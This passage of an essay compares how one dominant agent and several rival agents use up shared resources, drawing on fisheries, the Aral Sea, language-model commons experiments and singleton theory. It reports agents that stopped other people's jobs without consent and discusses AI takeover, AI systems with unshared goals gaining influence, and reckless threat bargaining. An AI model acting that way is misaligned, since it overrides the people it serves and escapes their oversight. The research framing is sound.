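An exchange could end the race without removing any firm by collecting orders for a fraction of a second, then carrying them all out together at a single price. In the example, the firms would have to outbid each other, which would push the price up to about £10.02 and leave the 2 pence with the seller. Arriving a few millionths of a second earlier would rarely help. Aquilina and colleagues predict, from their data and a model, that ending these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. The exchange they studied had not made the change.

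### Controllers without rivals

The fisheries and oil fields fit the theory of the sole owner. Their owners wanted profit over many years, and racing each other had reduced it. Once rivals could no longer take their fish or oil, the owners could earn more by going slowly. The number of competitors mattered less than whether one could take something from another by hurrying.

Even an owner who wants long-run profit may exhaust a slow-growing stock, as in the fish-war model, because selling all the fish at once and investing the money can earn more than waiting for the stock to grow. Costello and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory for extremely slow-growing species, but say it is rare in practice. They cite a study that found wiping out a stock isn't profitable under reasonable assumptions, even if the stock grows slowly, partly because the last fish are expensive to find.

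A government with other priorities can deplete a resource that nobody else is trying to take. The Soviet Union controlled the whole Aral Sea and most of the land that drained into it. From about 1960, it diverted more and more water from the sea's two main rivers to grow cotton and other crops. The sea shrank and became too salty for most of its fish, and commercial fishing ended in the early 1980s. Soviet planners had expected the sea to shrink and thought the crops were worth more. However, much of the diverted water was wasted because it leaked out of unlined canals before it reached a field.

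Rivalry may have played some part even here, because the Soviet Union wanted cotton for export and didn't want to depend on foreign suppliers. But no other user would have taken the water if the planners had left it in the rivers. The planners already had sole control of the sea, and this didn't save it because they wanted the water for cotton.

In the fisheries and oil fields, the owners still wanted profit after the rules changed. These cases therefore can't show how an AI agent with a different goal, such as landing as much fish as possible this month, would respond to the same rules.

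## Experiments with AI agents, together and alone

Researchers can vary both an AI agent's rivals and its goals, but experiments with language models have only partly done so. Most give a group of agents a shared stock. A few give one agent a task to do alone, but these tasks differ from the group tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the waste comes from the group.

### Five agents and a lake

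Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind, GovSim, in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, fishing ends permanently. A group that takes 50 tons a month for a year catches 600 tons, while a group that takes everything in the first month catches 100. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

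With Claude 3 Haiku and several other models, the agents took the whole resource in the first month of every run. GPT-4o did best, keeping it going all year in 8 of 15 runs. These models are long out of date. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the lake version three times per model and confirmed that large models could sustain the fish. They also mixed a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with a weaker one, GPT-4o mini, and found that strong models can lead weak ones to fish more sustainably.

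A collapse doesn't show why the agents took so much. If the other four take 20 tons each and one agent leaves its 20 in the lake, those will grow to 40 by next month, but its equal share will be only 8. So even a patient agent has a reason to take its 20 tons now if it expects the others to take theirs.

Piatti and colleagues mostly blame poor foresight. Groups lasted much longer when their instructions included a sentence applying universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everyone did the same. But the sentence also told the agents how much they could take without shrinking the stock, so it may have helped with their arithmetic more than their moral reasoning. That would fit Curvo and colleagues' finding that small models failed without the sentence, while large ones managed with or without it.

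GovSim comes closest to varying the agents' goals when it adds a newcomer to an established group. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined, told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 to 35. In one run, the newcomer took a lot at first, then cut back after the others talked to it. The newcomer hadn't seen the group's history, so its goal may not explain the whole difference.

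### A shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and compared them with calculated benchmarks. Four copies of one model each manage an electricity user who needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) every night and has 7.25 kWh left over from the day. To cover the missing 2.75 kWh, the user has to draw from a shared reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of its demand. If the reserve runs out, the user can buy expensive power from the grid.

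The reserve holds 60 kWh and starts half full. It renews fastest when half full and not at all when empty, and heavy use gradually reduces its capacity. Together the four users want 11 kWh a night from it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the speed of renewal so that this demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the most the reserve could renew in a round.

The instructions told each agent to keep its own electricity service going for as long as the run lasted. They also explained that draining the reserve would lower its capacity for everyone, including the agent itself, but they didn't ask the agents to cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken, and they didn't know that a run lasted 24 rounds. Each of the three models did ten runs at each level of demand. Two further checks brought the total to 180 runs.

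The main measure is the reserve gap, the average amount by which the reserve was below half full at the end of each round. It is 0 if the reserve never fell below that level and 1 if it was always empty.

| Demand compared with peak renewal | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

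The agents did no harm while the reserve could keep up with demand. At the highest level of demand, they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The same agents bore the cost later, buying more than 90 per cent of the grid power they needed in the second half of the run.

They could have avoided this with a small cut in demand. At the highest level, demand exceeded peak renewal by 1.83 kWh a night, or about 0.46 kWh per user, so each agent would have had to switch off only about 15 per cent of its flexible demand.

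More reasoning helped only Gemini. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised the reasoning effort, Gemini's gap at the highest demand fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while GPT's and Grok's didn't change significantly. They also cite an earlier study, *Corrupted by reasoning* (2025), in which reasoning models became free-riders in games about contributing to a shared good.

### Impatience or habit

The yardsticks suggest that rivalry among the four users does not explain the drained reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four self-interested users would do if each weighted the next round at a given fraction of the current one. They made the same calculation for a social planner who controls all four users.

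At a weight of 0.95, the self-interested users keep the reserve in good condition at every level of demand. At 0.90 they drain it when power is scarce, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582. The planner keeps it in good condition at both weights. So in these calculations, it takes both rivalry and this much impatience to drain the reserve. Rivalry and impatience interacted similarly in the fish war, although there even patient rivals ran the stock down.

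The real gaps were close to those of users with weights between 0.90 and 0.92, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers. They add that this describes the path of the reserve and doesn't measure how much the models value the future, since poor planning or a failure to understand renewal could produce the same path.

A simple rule fits the Grok groups as well as impatience does. Under this rule, each agent stores all its surplus, draws whatever else it needs every night, and switches nothing off until the reserve runs out. With this rule, the paper's equations give gaps of about 0.36 and 0.58 at the two scarce levels, and the reserve runs out in round 14 at the higher one. The Grok groups had gaps of 0.355 and 0.576, and their reserves ran out in round 14 on average.

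The calculated users with a weight of 0.90 have the same gaps because they, too, already draw everything they need, and greater impatience could hardly make them draw more. The match therefore can't show how impatient the Grok agents were, or whether they considered the future at all.

The agents were able to save power. If the Grok groups had kept using power freely after the reserve ran out, they would have bought about 112 kWh from the grid. They bought only 28 kWh on average, so they seem to have started switching things off when the reserve was nearly gone.

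A habit also explains the result of one extra check better than a fixed degree of impatience does. When renewal was fast and demand was higher, self-interested users with a weight of 0.90 had a calculated gap of only 0.193, while the three models had gaps between 0.63 and 0.72. Impatience could explain this only if the same models cared much less about the future when the reserve renewed faster.

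Every run had four agents, and the only single decision-maker was the calculated planner. The experiment therefore can't show whether one agent in charge of all four users would have saved the reserve. Even with no rivals, such an agent would have drained the reserve just as fast if it followed the rule the Grok groups appear to have followed.

### Groups that use too little

Groups of agents can also waste a resource by leaving it idle. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes such a case. Twelve agents each had a job to finish and could send it to service A or service B. After two rounds in which every agent used B, the experimenters sent one agent to A and eleven to B. A finished its one job and B finished two, which left nine agents with unfinished jobs for a last round.

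At that point A could finish six jobs and B two. When the experimenters told everyone about the success at A, agents began using it again, but sometimes all nine chose it. A then finished six jobs, the other three failed, and B went unused. A single agent assigning the jobs could have finished eight.

Selfishness doesn't explain this mistake, because with the other eight at A, an agent had a two in three chance of success there but was certain to succeed at B. All nine had the same instructions and couldn't see each other's choices, so they tended to judge the same option best. If they had known the capacities and each had picked A with a probability of 81 per cent, they would have finished 7.29 jobs on average, and no agent could have done better by changing only its own choice.

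### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) directly compares one agent with many. In each of its 77 scenarios, several people want something from the same limited resource. Either a single agent, the coordinator, serves all of them, or each person has a separate agent. The separate agents can usually message each other.

The scenarios come from four settings. In one, researchers share an overnight budget of tokens that can't cover all their jobs. In another, programmers want their corrections added to shared code before a deadline, but there are too few machines to test them all. In the third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so someone else's appointment has to move. In the fourth, a group orders food or books a trip together, and one person has a special request, such as paying more than an even share so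 that the others pay less.

| Share of the best possible result | Claude Opus 5, coordinator | Claude Opus 5, team | Claude Sonnet 5, coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: value of finished jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Shared code: value of corrections added | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

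In the group orders, coordinators honoured the special request about twice as often as teams did. Teams that couldn't exchange messages almost never honoured it. With the token budget, these teams achieved only 7 per cent of the best result with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

Most of these losses don't look like the result of agents racing each other. As the teams sharing a token budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Larger teams also spent more of their tokens on jobs they never finished. At the clinic, when Opus 5 agents failed an urgent patient, they had usually booked the patient for a later day rather than move a routine appointment.

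GPT and Qwen agents took resources by stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without their consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A takeover can move tokens to a more valuable job, so taking from a rival isn't always wasteful for the group.

Haste seems to matter in the group orders, even though the agents had nothing to gain by paying early. Someone had almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the message reached that agent's working text before it paid in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in a rerun without it.

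Replacing a team with a coordinator changes more than the number of agents. The coordinator has everyone's requests and tries to serve them all, while an agent in a team works for one person and may know little about the others. The coordinator's better results could come from having more information or a different goal.

The clinic setting gives some idea of how much information matters. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded in 93 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 97 per cent. When the facts arrived over several calls, the teams' rate fell to 57 per cent, but the coordinator's fell only to 93 per cent. For Opus 5, the gap between teams and coordinator was about the same either way, so its teams must have had some other problem.

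Better instructions closed the gap between teams and coordinators without removing any agents. At the clinic, teams were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on facts from other callers and book before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 teams in 92 per cent, both better than coordinators without them. In the token-budget setting, teams serving four or eight people outperformed the coordinator when they had a leader who ranked the jobs by value. Having nobody to set priorities was therefore a bigger problem than having several agents.

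The token-budget and shared-code settings also include a cleaner comparison, in which one agent serves one person and nobody else wants the resource. With the token budget, teams of eight and sixteen achieved a smaller share of the best possible result than these solo agents did. This is evidence that sharing itself lowers performance, although much of the loss came from agents that did too little.

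### Waste without a rival

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested agents that had no rivals. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, did four kinds of task, with ten trials of 100 steps for each. At every step, the agent saw the whole history of the trial and answered with a number or a pair of numbers.

In the harvesting task, the agent picks potatoes from a field that holds at most 20. If it takes 5 from a full field, the field is full again by the next step, so the agent can harvest about 500 in a trial. If it always takes everything, it gets 20 at first and then 1 per step, for a total of 119.

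Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that neither model did well. GPT-4o mini let the field fill up and then harvested too little, often repeating a pointless cycle of actions. The other model harvested so much that regrowth slowed, though it never stripped the field. People who managed a simulated stock alone also took both too little and too much.

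In a second task, the agent must keep a quantity, such as the level of food in a body, close to a target. Random changes lower the level by 1 per step on average, and the agent can only add to it. Both models generally succeeded, but they failed when they had to control two such levels at once, even though the levels didn't affect each other. They often pushed one level far above its target, and one of the models added more at every step.

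Impatience does not easily explain this behaviour, because the penalty is immediate. Each unit consumed earns 1 point, but if the level is more than 10 above the target, the agent loses 10 points per step for every unit of the difference. The agent can stop the loss only by adding nothing and waiting for the level to fall. The models could do this with one level but not with two.

In the last task, the agent divides 10 units per step between two goals. The more it has already collected for a goal, the less another unit is worth. Over 100 steps, an agent that balances the two goals earns about 337 points from harvesting, and one that puts everything into a single goal earns about 232. A separate penalty for imbalance subtracts 494 points from the single-goal agent in the final step, when its harvest adds less than 1.

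Both models often chose a single goal anyway. According to the project's code page, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly succeeded when told that balance was beneficial and failed otherwise. The page lists GPT-4o mini's attempts as failed.

In many trials, the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps before they drifted, and in some they did so for all 100 steps. Pihlakas and colleagues report that a model usually didn't recover once it had drifted. They read the logs and labelled the patterns by hand, because failures began at different steps and averages hid them. Labelling by hand makes sense for exploring what can go wrong, but it gives only a rough idea of how often it does.

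Pihlakas and colleagues compare the drifting models to runaway optimisers, which pursue one quantity without limit. They also suggest self-imitation as an explanation. By step 60, the prompt contains dozens of the model's own earlier answers, and a system trained to continue text may be continuing that pattern rather than maximising a quantity.

The simple format raises other doubts. An agent that must answer with only a number can't work through the problem in writing first. The instructions for the harvesting task also wrongly state that a stripped field never regrows, when it always produces at least one potato. And the agents never saw a combined score, although with penalties this large, almost any way of combining the points would favour balance.

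Both models are old and small, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. But somewhat stronger models had similar trouble in a longer task, *Vending-Bench* (2025), which Pihlakas and colleagues cite. In it, a single agent runs a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model tested had some runs that went badly wrong.

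### An experiment that varies both

None of these experiments varies the number of agents and the impatience of their goal independently. The energy reserve would suit such a test because benchmarks for it already exist. At the highest level of demand, one agent could control all four users, or four agents could control one each. The instructions would specify the points for each round's service and how much the next round counts compared with the current one.

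Testing three weights on the next round, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.5, would be enough to separate the main explanations. Calculations by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the best play at 0.95 and 0.90. At 0.5, even an agent with sole control should empty the reserve, because a kilowatt-hour left in a nearly empty reserve grows to at most 1.61 kilowatt-hours by the next round. Leaving it is worthwhile only if the next round counts for more than 1/1.61, or about 0.62.

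| Weight of the next round | One agent runs all four users | Four self-interested agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | keeps the reserve | keep the reserve |
| 0.90 | keeps the reserve | drain it |
| 0.5 | drains it | drain it |

If real agents behaved as in the table, removing competition would save the reserve only at the middle weight, because patient agents wouldn't drain it even when competing, and very impatient ones would drain it even when alone.

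Lone agents might instead drain the reserve as fast as groups do at every weight. In that case, neither rivals nor the stated goal would explain the waste. The experimenter could then show the agents a forecast of the reserve at their current rate of use. If they cut back, they had misunderstood how the reserve renews, but otherwise a habit from training would be the more likely cause.

Lone agents might also keep the reserve at 0.95 while groups drain it. Rivals would then do more harm than the theory predicts for patient users, perhaps because each agent expects the others to grab what they can. But the agents might also fail to coordinate. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter could add a third arrangement, in which four separate agents all aim to serve the whole group. If they drained the reserve too, conflicting goals couldn't be the reason.

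It is also possible that the stated weight matters and the number of agents does not. For example, groups and lone agents might both keep the reserve when the weight is 0.95 and drain it when the weight is 0.90. The instruction to be impatient would then be causing the waste, and removing rivals would not reduce it.

The test would take little compute, with only 90 runs per model (ten for each combination of three weights and three arrangements) and about 6,500 short decisions. Its main weakness is that instructions change the goals an agent is given, which may differ from the goals it learned in training. A version requiring more compute would train copies of a model with different discount rates, then test each copy alone and in groups, with identical instructions.

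## What follows for one dominant agent or several

In the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, one AI agent serving a whole group usually wasted less than a team of agents that each served one person. Some writers also expect less waste in a unipolar outcome, where a singleton holds decisive power. They assume that the singleton would have a single goal and would pursue it patiently, but having no rivals doesn't guarantee either.

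### The case for a single power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Singletons Rule OK*, argues that many independent powers would waste resources in two ways. If each can attack any other, all must spend heavily on defence and deterrence. If no central system assigns property in space, they race to seize it, as in Hanson's model. Bostrom adds that arms races use up resources even when they don't lead to war.

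A comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of a rainforest, where trees grow trunks to rise above neighbours competing for the same sunlight. If every tree stayed a metre tall, the forest would catch about as much light and save nearly all the wood.

A singleton has no equals to arm against and can decide who settles where. But becoming one may take a lot of resources. Hanson, in the same discussion, warned that an AI project that declared a plan to take over the world could provoke serious conflict. Under the contest formula with m = 1, two contenders for total control would together use up resources worth half the value of that control. A singleton could also form by agreement. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system for running the galaxy that 80 per cent of the galaxy's inhabitants can vote to change.

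### Rivals inside a singleton

A singleton can contain people or AI agents who want different things. Another comment under Yudkowsky's essay objects that if a group controls the singleton, the struggle to control that group becomes all-important.

That struggle can bring back the haste that a singleton is supposed to end. Suppose a party governs the whole world, has a discount rate of 0.01 per year, and loses office at a constant rate of 0.24 per year to a successor that would cancel any unfinished project. The party then faces the same equation as the patient agent with a rival in the small model. It finishes a project at time 0.69 and spends 14.5, whereas with no risk of losing office it would finish at 3.2 and spend 3.1.

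A singleton's departments can waste resources too. If ten of them lobby for an extra budget of 100, they spend a total of 90 on lobbying, according to the contest formula with m = 1. The singleton can prevent this by giving each department 10, a remedy that independent powers lack.

Distance makes such remedies slow. If a colony 50 light-years away starts using up its star quickly, the central government finds out 50 years later, and its order to stop takes another 50 years to arrive. For a colony in the Andromeda galaxy, the exchange takes about five million years. The government therefore has to set its colonies' goals before they leave, but the copies it sends may change on the way or after they arrive.

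Colonies could also police each other. Bostrom says a shared moral code could count as a singleton if it tells agents to favour others who follow it and they can monitor and enforce it well enough. Neighbouring colonies could then act against a cheat without waiting for orders. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about whether they would. One argued that settlers shaped by a competition to spread would not punish anyone if doing so slowed them down. Another replied that the punishers could keep some of the cheat's resources.

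### A singleton may be impatient

A singleton that did have one goal could still be in a hurry, because the absence of rivals removes the rival hazard but doesn't change the discount rate. In a 1998 email, when the concept was new, Bostrom connected singletons with global efficiency but added that the concept doesn't specify what they would be efficient for.

A singleton with a discount rate of 0.05 per year would give up about 5 × 10²¹ units of resources a thousand years from now to get one more unit today. If it shared the world with a patient agent, that agent could offer it resources now in exchange for its share of future resources, but a singleton has no one to trade with.

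A badly run singleton also has no rivals to overtake it. Bostrom notes that a state with a ruinous economic system may lose ground to other states, copy them or see its people leave, whereas a singleton has no other states to correct it in these ways. Some singletons would also need extra layers of bureaucracy. Assadi cites Hanson's worry that a world government might "rot", as companies, legal systems and software seem to do with age. A patient singleton might therefore avoid racing and still waste a great deal through neglect.

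### Dividing the prize

Several agents can avoid a race if they agree on how to divide the prize. Suppose two of them want an asteroid belt worth 100. In a contest with m = 1, each spends 25 for an even chance of winning, so each expects a net gain of 25. If they split the belt in half instead, each gets 50. Any division that gives each of them more than 25 is better for both than the contest.

With m = 0.1, each spends only 2.5 and expects 47.5, so both prefer a division to racing only if each side's share is between 47.5 and 52.5. The width of that range equals the total amount the race would waste. The less a race would waste, therefore, the less agents gain from a deal and the more likely a small disagreement over shares is to prevent one.

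Agents can gain even more if they differ in patience. Suppose two agents each own 50 units of resources now and 50 more that will arrive in 30 years. The patient agent has a discount rate of zero, and the impatient one has a rate of 0.05 per year. Anything they invest now doubles in 30 years. The impatient agent values its later 50 units at about 11 units today. The patient agent would trade up to 25 units now for them, since investing 25 would also give it 50 units in 30 years. If it trades 18, both are better off. The impatient agent then uses 68 units at once, while the patient one has 32 left to invest and owns all 100 of the later units.

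Agents could also merge by building a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. They would no longer need to guard a border against each other, but each would have to trust that the successor pursued the mixture they agreed on.

People have made such agreements without a ruler. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences in the 1970s and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting spot, then each moved along by one every day. Everyone eventually fished the best spots, so nobody gained by racing to them. The fishers monitored compliance themselves.

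Assadi also reports Ben Garfinkel's argument that growing wealth should make conflict less attractive, because people who already have a lot care less about gaining more. That may hold for people, but an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values each additional one equally.

### Why they may race anyway

One obstacle is that a promise may be worthless once the balance of power has changed. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, gives the example of two countries that agree on who would probably win a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stronger country has a 60 per cent chance of winning territory worth 100, and that each side would lose 10 by fighting. The weaker country can expect 30 from a war, so an offer of 40 looks better. But if holding the other 60 raises the stronger country's chance of winning a later war to 80 per cent, the weaker country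 could then expect only 10 from fighting, and the stronger country could take back nearly everything above that. If the weaker country expects this to happen soon, it does better to fight now.

AI agents might make promises that people can't. They could place resources in escrow that they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build what Assadi calls treaty bots, machines designed to enforce an agreement. Some writers expect very capable AIs to show each other their code to prove what they will do. Assadi doubts this would be enough, since the code of a large neural network may be almost as hard to read as a brain.

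Even ordinary code can deceive an expert. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software was supposed to confirm that an object was a real nuclear weapon before a country got credit for dismantling it. The winning program looked harmless but also approved objects that contained very little nuclear material.

Agents may also disagree about who is stronger. If both countries think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war after subtracting the damage it would suffer. Together they want at least 120 out of 100, so they fight. Sharing what they know would help, but it can weaken the side that shares. Assadi's example is that if the United States tried to prove its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, it might make them easier to destroy. The oil companies that delayed unitisation for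 years had a similar problem, since each knew more about its own land than the others did.

Solving both problems might still not be enough. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, considers why agents that can make binding commitments and share information would ever make incompatible demands. One reason is that the best response to a demand may be a bad policy to adopt in advance. If a rival has irrevocably demanded 60 out of 100, accepting 40 is better than getting nothing. But if an agent is known to accept 40, rivals have a reason to demand 60. Two agents that both try to commit first may each lock in a demand for 60 before learning what the other has done, which would take a century if they were 100 light-years apart.

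An agent can make such demands unprofitable by refusing them some of the time. Suppose the prize is 100 and a refusal leaves both with nothing. If the agent accepts a demand for 60 with a probability of 82 per cent, the rival can expect 49.2, slightly less than the 50 it would get from an even split. But this deters only a rival that knows about the policy before committing to a demand. If the rival has already committed, both still end up with nothing 18 per cent of the time.

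### Threats that a cautious agent can't copy

Whether bargaining is fair to every goal depends on an assumption that Christiano (2019) describes in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose AI systems with goals that people don't share control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people control the rest. The assumption is that for any strategy these systems could use to influence the long-run future, a similar-sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains about as much influence, which they can decide how to use later. If people form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI systems, they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

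If the assumption holds, racing gives no agent a lasting advantage, whatever its goal. The others can match anything one agent does to seize resources, in proportion to what they own. Racing makes them all worse off, and an agreement to stop would leave their shares about the same.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The first is that people may be unable to build AI that reliably does what they want. Another is that people care about things besides the distant future. If the AI devotes all its resources to gaining influence and people devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of influence rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. An agent that cares only about the long run can therefore gain influence without wasting anything.

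Threats are the most important way the assumption can fail when parties bargain over a race. Wei Dai, who has debated the assumption with Christiano, objects that the proof behind it requires a fixed total to share, whereas a race can destroy part of the prize. Parties that can credibly threaten to destroy resources, or to risk doing so, have an advantage that more cautious or altruistic parties can't copy.

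For example, two agents would normally split a prize of 100 equally. One is reckless and regards the destruction of everything as no worse than getting nothing. The other also cares about the people who would die, and counts destruction as a loss of 900. The reckless agent demands 90 and commits itself so that, if the other refuses, it will take a step with a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything. If the step does not destroy everything, they split the prize equally. The cautious agent's expected payoff from refusing is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 900 = −45, so it accepts 10.

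The cautious agent gains nothing by making the same threat, because the reckless one can expect 0.9 × 50 = 45 if it refuses, which is better than 10. The cautious agent's threat is also harder to believe, since carrying it out would leave that agent 95 worse off than an even split, compared with only 5 for the reckless agent.

The agents in this example destroy nothing and use the whole prize, so measured waste would be zero. But nine tenths of the prize goes to the agent that cared least about a catastrophe.

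Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is, but can imagine it being very serious. He thinks the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use as a starting point. He notes that a large majority can stop a minority instead of copying its strategy. That works against a small group of reckless agents if the majority can act before the group can carry out its threats.

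### Efficient use and good use

A singleton can be efficient at something worthless. Suppose rivals use up 40 of 100 units of resources in a race and use the other 60 to support happy lives. A patient singleton that turns 99 units into paperclips has wasted far less by its own standards, but people would prefer the outcome with rivals.

The choice is harder if nobody knows in advance which agents have good goals. Suppose only one of ten agents has goals that people would endorse. If one of the ten becomes a singleton at random, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 units of resources go to good use. If the ten race instead, using up half the resources and dividing the rest equally, the good agent is certain to get 5 units.

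If value is proportional to resources, the singleton is the better choice, since it gives an average of 10 units and the race gives 5. But suppose value rises only with the square root of resources, so that four times as many are twice as good. The singleton is then worth 0.1 × √100 = 1 on average, and the race is worth √5, or about 2.2. In that case, losing half the resources to the race is better than taking an all-or-nothing gamble on the singleton. Bostrom likewise warns that a singleton concentrates all the risk in one place.

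If the ten agreed to divide the units equally without racing, the good agent would certainly get 10 units. This matches the singleton's average, and it beats both alternatives when value rises with the square root of the units received. But the good agent might not get an equal share, because threats are likely to work on it.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that people who are unsure what is good should prefer a singleton, because it could later dissolve itself, whereas nobody could recall a wave of settlers spreading through space. This is an advantage if the singleton stays open to changing its mind. However, Bostrom thinks surveillance and control over people's minds might make a singleton permanently stable, and a bad one would not want to dissolve.

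### Choosing the future

Even if they make no mistakes, patient agents with good goals may also lose control of what happens. Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi names three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack.

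Strong defences would help because a group that nobody can conquer can ignore its competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands may have remained hunter-gatherers because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Similarly, an agent that can defend its territory against anyone can use that territory at its own pace, as a sole owner would, however many neighbours it has.

If competition is bound to decide the future when all three conditions fail, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that they all fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 60 per cent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed. The chance that all three fail is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. Assadi claims that ruling out an evolutionary future takes great confidence in at least one of the conditions.

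Assadi suggests that promoting cooperation between independent powers may be more promising than trying to create a world government, which could become a tyranny. A global dictatorship could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with.

A separate question is whether competition would keep changing what agents want. The best reason to think it would stop is that an agent with stable goals can compete as hard as any other now and pursue those goals later, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. Assadi adds that advanced AI systems wouldn't have to age or die, and might be able to return to an earlier state if their goals drifted.

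The best reply is that keeping goals stable takes effort, and agents that don't care about stability can skip it. Suppose two agents start with equal resources and repeatedly replace themselves with better versions. One accepts any more powerful successor, and its resources double every year. The other checks that each successor shares its goals, and its resources double every 1.1 years. After 11 years, the careful agent has half as much as the careless one, and after 110 years about a thousandth as much.

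In this example, the outcome depends on how long the agents keep redesigning themselves. If they run out of improvements or unclaimed resources after 11 years, the careful agent still holds a third of everything and can use it as it always intended. If checking successors also gets easier with practice, it keeps more. Competition therefore seems most likely to change what agents want if the period of rapid redesign is long and checking a successor stays difficult.

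### Four possible futures

The table varies both the number of agents and their patience. The percentages come from the fish war, with β = 0.95 for patient users and 0.1 for impatient ones, so they illustrate the pattern and don't predict what AI agents would do. The table leaves out mixed groups, in which patient agents may be able to give impatient ones more now in exchange for a larger share later.

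| | Patient goals | Impatient goals |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Slow use with little waste, if the agent feels secure and understands the resource. A sole owner leaves 47.5 per cent of the stock each season. People managing a stock alone in experiments often misjudged it. | Fast use, although nobody else could take what it leaves. A sole owner leaves 5 per cent. The Soviet Union had sole control of the Aral Sea and drained it, though for the sake of cotton and not mainly out of impatience. |
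| Several agents | Fast use if they can't make agreements that last, and slow use if they can. Two rivals leave 31 per cent. In Ostrom's experiments, regular discussions raised groups' extra earnings from 21 to 73 per cent of the maximum. | The fastest use. Two rivals leave 2.6 per cent, so removing one saves little. In Cave's version of the fish war, threats can't hold an agreement together because the punishment comes too late to matter. |
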